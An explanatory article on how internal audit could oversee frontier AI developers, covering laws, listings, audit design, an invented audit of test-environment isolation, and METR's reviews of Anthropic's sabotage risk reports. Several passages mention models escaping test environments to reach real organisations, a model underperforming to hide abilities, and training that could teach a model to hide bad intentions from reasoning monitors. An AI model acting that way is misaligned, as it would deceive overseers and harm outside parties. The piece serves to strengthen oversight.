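New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The act does not require internal audit either, but the regulator also supervises banks and insurers, where internal audit is routine, so its examiners may be quicker than most to ask for an audit report.

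Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

On that description, the companies promised to have controls, have an outsider examine them and inform directors of the result. The obvious gap is internal audit. Without it, the external auditor would start from management's account of the controls, and the committee would hear from an independent source only when the external auditor visited. The commitments don't prevent a company from adding internal audit, and an external auditor would probably welcome it.

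The profession has asked for more, though in general terms. In March, the IIA's president urged Congress to build "robust governance and assurance mechanisms" into federal AI law (*IIA Issues Statement on the White House National Artificial Intelligence Legislative Framework*, 2026). He called internal auditors "uniquely positioned" to help, but the IIA represents internal auditors and so has an interest in that claim. He did not ask Congress to require developers to have an internal audit function.

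| Rule | Internal audit | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Named as one way to provide assurance | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act behind it binds |
| California's SB 53 | Permitted, not mentioned | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Permitted, not required | Yes, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Permitted; the promises concern controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |
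| New York Stock Exchange listing rule | Required | Yes, for companies listed there |
| Nasdaq listing rules | Permitted, not required | No duty to have one |

### What a stock market listing brings, and when

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest share offering on record. OpenAI has not listed. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the listing until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

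Anthropic's choice of exchange matters because Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, which also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, but it still needs an independent audit committee. A newly listed company can build up that committee over its first year.

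The Sarbanes-Oxley duties start later, because a newly public company can leave management's assessment of its financial controls out of its first annual report. Anthropic's first assessment will therefore describe its controls at the end of 2027, and investors will read it in early 2028. Under the present rules, the external auditor's opinion on those controls would come with it, because by then Anthropic will have been reporting to the SEC for more than a year and outsiders will almost certainly hold far more than $700 million of its shares.

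The SEC's proposal would postpone the auditor's opinion by four years, because new companies would wait five years whatever their size or revenue (Venable, *SEC proposes public company reporting reform*, 2026). Anthropic's five years end in November 2031, so its auditor's first attestation would cover the end of that year.

Congress gives new companies some relief for up to five years, but a company loses it once its revenue passes a limit. Anthropic was already too big to qualify when it filed. The SEC would therefore give a company worth over $1 trillion an exemption that Congress reserved for much smaller companies.

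| Developer | Listing | Management's first assessment | First attestation, present rules | First attestation, SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
| OpenAI | Expected in the first half of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2032 |
| xAI, through SpaceX | Since June 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
| Google DeepMind, through Alphabet | Long established | Already yearly | Already yearly | No change |
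| Meta | Long established | Already yearly | Already yearly | No change |

The dates assume that each company's financial year ends in December and that the SEC adopts its proposal unchanged, which it may not do. Georgiev questions whether the SEC has the authority to make the change. Congress exempted smaller companies from the attestation by referring to the SEC's own categories, and he doubts that this lets the agency redraw them until most companies are exempt. A&O Shearman thinks the reforms, even once adopted, might not survive a change of administration, so a later SEC could make Anthropic's first attestation due earlier again.

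If OpenAI lists on the New York Stock Exchange, it will need an internal audit function within a year, or within five years if the SEC grants the exchange's request for a longer delay. It would probably set one up even if it listed on Nasdaq, which doesn't require one, because management will need somebody to test its controls.

### Why the auditors can stop at the accounts

A stock market listing is therefore likely to lead a developer without an internal audit department to create one, but the department is needed for work on financial statements. Suppose a developer releases a model without the biology test that its safety framework requires. If its revenue is recorded correctly and every supplier payment has two approvals, management can truthfully report that its financial controls are effective, the external auditor can agree, and internal audit can confirm all the tests behind both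 conclusions. All three would have done this work correctly without examining the release.

Anthropic's accounts alone could occupy a new internal audit department for years. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It made a net loss of $23.29 billion in the third quarter, mainly because of a charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Such notes are hard to value. An error of 1% in the commitments would be about $9 billion, more than half of the quarter's revenue. A sensible audit chief would start with the accounts, particularly because management's first assessment is due in little more than a year.

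Even the New York rule would not require internal audit to cover the safety of AI models. Its reference to risk management is broad enough to include their risks, but the exchange doesn't specify which ones internal audit must cover. A board could leave safety to the research department and still meet the rule.

Securities laws apply to safety indirectly. A listed company must have disclosure controls, which are procedures to ensure that whatever it has to report to investors is complete and on time. If a developer's annual report contains the sentence "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release", but engineers know that two models were released without this testing, good disclosure controls should bring that to the attention of the executives who sign the report. Internal auditors could check the sentence against the test records. However, the external auditor gives no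 opinion on disclosure controls, and the internal auditors' check would cover only whether the sentence is true, so an accurate description of weak testing would pass.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a further duty because both are public benefit corporations, companies that must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires such companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have pursued their purpose, with supporting facts. The law doesn't require an independent check of the report, although a company can commit itself to outside certification. Internal audit could test the report's facts as it tests management's other claims, if the board included the report in the audit plan.

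A regulator can extend binding duties of this kind well beyond the accounts. After Facebook, now Meta, mishandled users' data, it agreed in 2019 to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion and accept an order on privacy. The order required an independent privacy committee on the board and an outside assessor to review the privacy programme every two years. It also required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with penalties if he knowingly signed a false certificate. Having to sign these certificates gives a chief executive a strong reason to want someone to test the controls first.

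## How an internal audit function at an AI developer would work

A developer's board would have to decide what internal auditors should do about AI safety, because neither a stock market listing nor the European code settles it. Gomez and colleagues divide the decision into four questions: what to audit, who does the work, what the auditors may see, and how often to repeat the audits. They compare the options using the profession's standards and practice in other industries. Their ratings of cost or risk as low, medium or high are judgements, because they didn't try any of the options at a developer.

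### What to audit

Auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions about it.

| | The model | The systems around it | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block harmful answers | Access to weights, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | Who decides on releases, what reaches the board, who can overrule whom |
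| How quickly findings go out of date | Quickly | Moderately | Slowly |
| Cost | High | Medium | Low |
| Disruption to releases | High | Medium | Low |

Auditors who confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests do not learn whether a thief could copy its weights and run it without the filters. Testing the monitoring can show whether staff would notice a user tricking the model into planning a cyberattack, but not how often such tricks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest, and probably the easiest to pass with good paperwork. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures but left known software flaws unrepaired, which attackers used in 2017.

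Gomez and colleagues rate a combination of all three as the most resilient, because auditors working on one layer can notice faults in another. To combine them without auditing everything, they have the audit team start from a harm, such as a criminal using the model for a large cyberattack, and trace the steps that would lead to it. The team then audits the controls that could interrupt those steps: the test for hacking ability, the filter, the monitoring of users, the incident team and the release decision. In their sample plan, audits of the hacking tests, the filters and the incident team take 280 days of auditors' time, more than one person works in a year.

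A new department of four or five people could easily spread itself too thin this way. Like the three lines, the combination also protects less than it seems to if every audit relies on the same records, such as an evaluation log that omits a test. A small team would probably do better to start with the systems, because ordinary auditors already have most of the skills for that work and the findings are more likely to still apply after the next release.

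### Who does the work

An in-house team works within the developer's own security arrangements and remembers what it found last year, but outsiders may not believe it. An outsourced team can start sooner, already knows how to plan audits and write for a board, and looks more independent. But the developer has to send sensitive information outside the company, or hold it back and get a weaker audit.

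Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture of in-house staff and outside specialists. The audit chief is an employee responsible for the charter, the plan and the reports, and she brings in specialists for subjects such as model evaluation or computer security. The mixture can change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced the whole function in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it itself.

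To limit leaks, they suggest that only the audit chief might see the most sensitive material, while the specialists work from checklists and validated answers. This could defeat the purpose of hiring specialists, because a model evaluation goes unaudited if the audit chief can't judge it and the specialist can't see it. It seems better to have the specialist review the evidence on site than to withhold it from her.

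Specialists can also have conflicts of interest. Few firms understand frontier models, and developers already commission tests from some of them, so a firm could end up auditing its own work. The board could forbid this, but it might then find no qualified firm to hire for some subjects.

### What the auditors may see

Under the IIA's Standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to information. At an AI developer, however, an auditor with a copy of the weights would be a security risk herself. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds, which they take from Homewood and colleagues:

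- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes, which show what the company intends;
- procedural, such as written procedures and system documents, which show how the controls should work;
- operational, such as interviews and incident records, which show what staff do in practice;
- technical, such as logs, test results, code and weights, which show what the systems and models did.

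An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge the design of a control, but not whether anybody follows it. A review of documents can still be useful. METR reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether people could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to do dangerous things, and made recommendations from the documents alone, without access to the weights. Apollo Research had more access to two other OpenAI models. For a limited time and at a limited rate, its researchers could read the private reasoning that the models produce before they answer.

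Gomez and colleagues recommend matching each auditor's access to their job. Generalist auditors would read governance documents on the company's ordinary computers. Technical specialists would examine logs and models in a "clean room", a closed system that has no outside network connection, prevents copying and records everything they do. If the developer still refuses access, the auditors should give only limited assurance and state what they could not see.

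A head of security who can refuse auditors' requests "for security reasons" can block an awkward audit, and the reason will sometimes be true. The clean room's records would also show managers what the auditors were examining. The board should therefore approve the limits on auditors' access, and somebody outside management should hold the records.

The conflict is limited because most audits don't need the weights. An auditor checking whether anyone copied a model without permission, for example, needs the access log rather than the model.

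### An invented audit

Suppose a developer measures each new model's hacking ability by letting it attack imitation company networks. These test environments must have no connection to the internet, or the model might attack someone who never agreed to take part. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. As a control, the developer has somebody check that every hazardous test environment is isolated before a run.

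The auditor needs a criterion to test against. The developer's safety framework requires "suitably isolated" environments, which is too vague to test. The evaluation team's procedure is more useful. It requires an engineer who did not build the environment to try to reach ten outside addresses from inside it, record that every attempt failed, and sign the record before the run begins. If anybody changes the environment afterwards, the engineer must repeat the check. The auditor and the head of evaluations agree in writing to use this standard so that they don't argue about it once there are results.

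She then tests the design. An outside security specialist builds two copies of a test environment, each with a deliberate hole, and an engineer who doesn't know about the holes runs the check and finds both. This shows that the check is worth doing, but it doesn't prove that the check would catch every hole.

She needs a complete list of runs to get evidence that people carry it out. The evaluation team's log has 840 for January to June. Before sampling from it, she compares it with the infrastructure team's separate records of computing time, because nobody is likely to have checked a run that nobody logged. Those records show 874 runs. Engineers had launched the 34 missing from the log by hand, outside the usual launch system.

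The auditor draws 60 runs at random from the 874. For each one, she compares the times of the signed check, the last change to the environment and the start of the run. Fifty-five are in order. In three, an engineer had changed the environment after the check. The other two were launched by hand with no check.

Five failures in 60 is 8.3%, which would mean failures in about 73 of the 874 runs, but this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100, is about 3% to 18%, or roughly 25 to 160 runs.

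For a payment control, that estimate would be most of the result. But a single bad run here could do serious harm, so the auditor must also find out what happened in the runs that went wrong. She examines all 34 launches by hand and finds no check for 31 of them. She then asks for the network records of every unchecked run she has identified. One run connected to a software supplier's server and downloaded files, apparently without causing harm. She reports this the same day, because the company may need to warn the supplier and its lawyers must decide whether the law requires a report.

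The written finding could follow the layout that Gomez and colleagues use for their own specimen:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Five of 60 sampled runs began without a valid isolation check. Engineers launched 34 runs by hand, and 31 of those had no check. |
| Impact | A model under test for hacking could reach real organisations. One run connected to an outside server. |
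| Recommendation | No hazardous run should be able to start without a valid check, and any change to the environment should cancel the check. |
| Management's response | Agreed. Launches by hand will stop within two weeks, and changes will cancel checks automatically within 60 days. |
| Owner | Head of evaluations |

The recommendation describes the required result, and the engineers decide how to achieve it. If the auditor designed the new launch system, she could not give assurance on it the following year.

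The audit chief takes the finding to the board's risk committee. The head of research thinks it deserves a medium rating because nobody was harmed. The audit chief gives the committee both ratings and the reasons for each, since the directors have to decide how much of this risk to accept. She also tells them that the audit covered only the check, not the models, so a capable model might still escape from an environment that had passed.

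A good director would then ask whether the people who approved the last release had seen the results of the 34 runs missing from the log, a question the audit didn't cover. If they saw only the log, they may have decided without some of the evidence.

In October the auditor tries to launch a run by hand from an ordinary engineer's account, and the system blocks it. She again uses the records of computing time to sample another 60 runs, all made since the repair, and every one has valid checks. If the failure rate were still 8.3%, a clean sample of 60 would have only about a 0.5% chance of occurring. She can tell the committee that the rate has almost certainly fallen, but not that it is zero.

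### How often to return

By October the developer has probably released another model. If major releases keep coming about every 110 days, three newer models will be out when the auditor returns a year after her first visit. Internal auditors elsewhere often visit low-risk areas only every two or three years, which would be long enough for six to nine newer models to come out after a finding.

Some findings become obsolete faster than others. Suppose each release has a one in four chance of changing the test environments enough to make the isolation finding obsolete. The chance that it still holds after three releases is 0.75³, or 42%. If a finding about who approves releases has only a 5% chance of becoming obsolete each time, the chance that it still holds after three releases is 86%. Both rates are invented, but a difference like this is why Gomez and colleagues would audit governance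 yearly and look at models more often.

Gomez and colleagues found few examples of auditing everything every quarter, even in high-risk industries, because each audit takes weeks of work from both the auditors and the people they audit. At an AI developer, many of those people would be the safety staff, who would have less time for testing models. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the areas of highest risk, for instance after a serious incident.

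A quick unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Even if it began on the day of a release, it could finish as late as halfway to the next release.

The remaining option is continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time. A program could compare the computing records with the isolation checks every night and report any run without a check. Gomez and colleagues think this works best for the systems around the model, but warn that the program is expensive to build and that someone then has to audit it.

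Continuous auditing can also leave internal audit running part of the control. If internal audit's nightly comparison is what catches unchecked runs, the evaluation team will come to depend on it. It would be safer for management to run the comparison and for internal audit to test it from time to time.

Changing the audit plan takes much less work than repeating the audits, since it mostly requires the audit chief's time. Gomez and colleagues recommend reviewing the plan at set points during the year, such as every quarter, and give an example of how quickly priorities can change. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work. An audit plan written in July 2025 might have ranked cyberattacks too low.

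Brundage and colleagues, who write about outside audits, propose another way to handle findings that go out of date. They would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and the safety settings, and downgrade it automatically when one of them changes. An internal auditor could likewise state that her isolation finding lapses if the engineers replace the launch system. Directors would then know when their assurance had ended, which they can't tell from a date on the cover. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count.

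### Whether outside auditors could use the work

Outside auditors of AI developers have no equivalent of the PCAOB's rules on using internal audit's work. They could borrow the tests financial auditors apply, which cover the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and the risk associated with the control.

The hypothetical audit does fairly well on competence. The auditor found the missing runs and kept a record of her sample, and a specialist built the faulty environments. But competence varies by subject. The same team might be unable to tell whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test to hide its abilities, so an outside auditor should not rely on the team for that judgment.

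Objectivity is harder to achieve. The audit chief in the example rightly reports to a committee of the board, but AI developers often pay staff partly in shares. An internal auditor whose savings depend on the next release has a reason to review it leniently. Brundage and colleagues say that an outside firm's lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer. A board could pay its internal auditors entirely in cash, although this might make it harder to hire good ones.

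Brundage and colleagues also say in a footnote that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give credible assurance. That doesn't rule out using its work. A financial auditor wouldn't sign an opinion based only on internal audit, but she may do fewer tests of her own because of it.

Outside auditors' reliance on internal audit should also depend on risk. A failed isolation check could have very serious consequences, but checking whether a signature came before a run takes little judgement. Outside auditors could use much of internal audit's sample if they repeated some of it and compared the log with the computing records themselves. Deciding that a model is too weak to help with a biological weapon is both risky and a matter of judgement, so they should reach their own view.

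How much they can use also depends on how sure they need to be. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What the outside auditors rely on | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model from outside, and the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
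| 2, moderate | Months | Mostly their own evidence, from samples of logs, records and interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, inspections with little or no notice, several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

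They call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Internal audit's work would probably be most useful at level 2. At level 1, outside auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so an internal audit report would be one more company statement, though a better-tested one. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that it ran them as described. They could also repeat a sample of internal audit's tests instead of all of them, and spend the time saved on areas that nobody had tested. Level 4 requires several teams with no shared dependencies, so no two teams could start from internal audit's list of runs. Internal audit's findings might still show outsiders where to look.

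Internal auditors could also help outsiders avoid a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which the outsiders examine the best-known model, find it well controlled, and never learn about an unreleased model that staff use with fewer restrictions. Internal auditors who have compared the official list of models with the computing records would know what was missing from the list.

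The most natural use of internal audit's work is in third-party compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of these. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and similar papers and grades the framework as it stands, and the developer announces only that a review took place. The more ambitious version is yearly and adds a firm that specialises in testing models, interviews with staff, and a short list of controls that the reviewers can test. The developer also agrees beforehand to delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version adds technical evidence and a much longer list of controls. Homewood and colleagues think either of the simpler versions is achievable for a developer's first review.

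Writing the list of controls is a large part of the expense, and internal audit would already have done some of it. Homewood and colleagues, for example, break one aim, keeping the argument for a model's safety accurate after release, into five controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, including a quarterly review of threats. The invented audit turned "suitably isolated" into a testable rule in much the same way.

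They also suggest that a developer could carry out an internal review to find and fix problems before the outside reviewers arrive. This would save money, but it could mislead the reviewers. If the evaluation team ignored the isolation check for five months and then followed it for the three weeks before the review, a reviewer who looked only at recent runs would find nothing wrong. Reviewers should therefore ask for the internal auditors' original findings as well as the repaired controls.

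### What happened when METR reviewed Anthropic

Outsiders have already worked with material from a developer's internal reviewers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written by Anthropic's staff, argued that there was very little risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. Anthropic published it with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR.

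Gomez and colleagues describe METR's assurance as resting mainly on Anthropic's answers to a list of detailed assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that METR also read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about its abilities. But METR depended on the answers for several things it couldn't observe, such as whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability.

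METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account didn't substantially contradict the answers, but one interview is a weak test. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, a single interview had a 20% chance of revealing this. Ten interviews would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

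Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure might learn to keep its bad intentions out of what it writes, and people who monitor the reasoning would not see them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's follow-up question worked, which is a good argument for having outside reviewers, and also for testing answers internally before giving them to those reviewers. An internal auditor with access to the training records could have asked what "negligible" meant and who had measured it. She could also have compared the computing estimates with the company's usage records, which METR could not do.

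METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, though some of these were new. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

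In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research, also draws on evidence from METR's previous review, including a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

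These reviews assess whether an argument about a model is sound, which takes so much judgement that outside reviewers should rely very little on insiders' conclusions. They can rely more on insiders' work in checking the facts behind the argument. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, because a claim to have found no worrying incidents is more convincing when people have looked for them. Checking whether an incident log is complete is ordinary audit work, and an internal auditor would do it in much the same way as she found the 34 missing runs.
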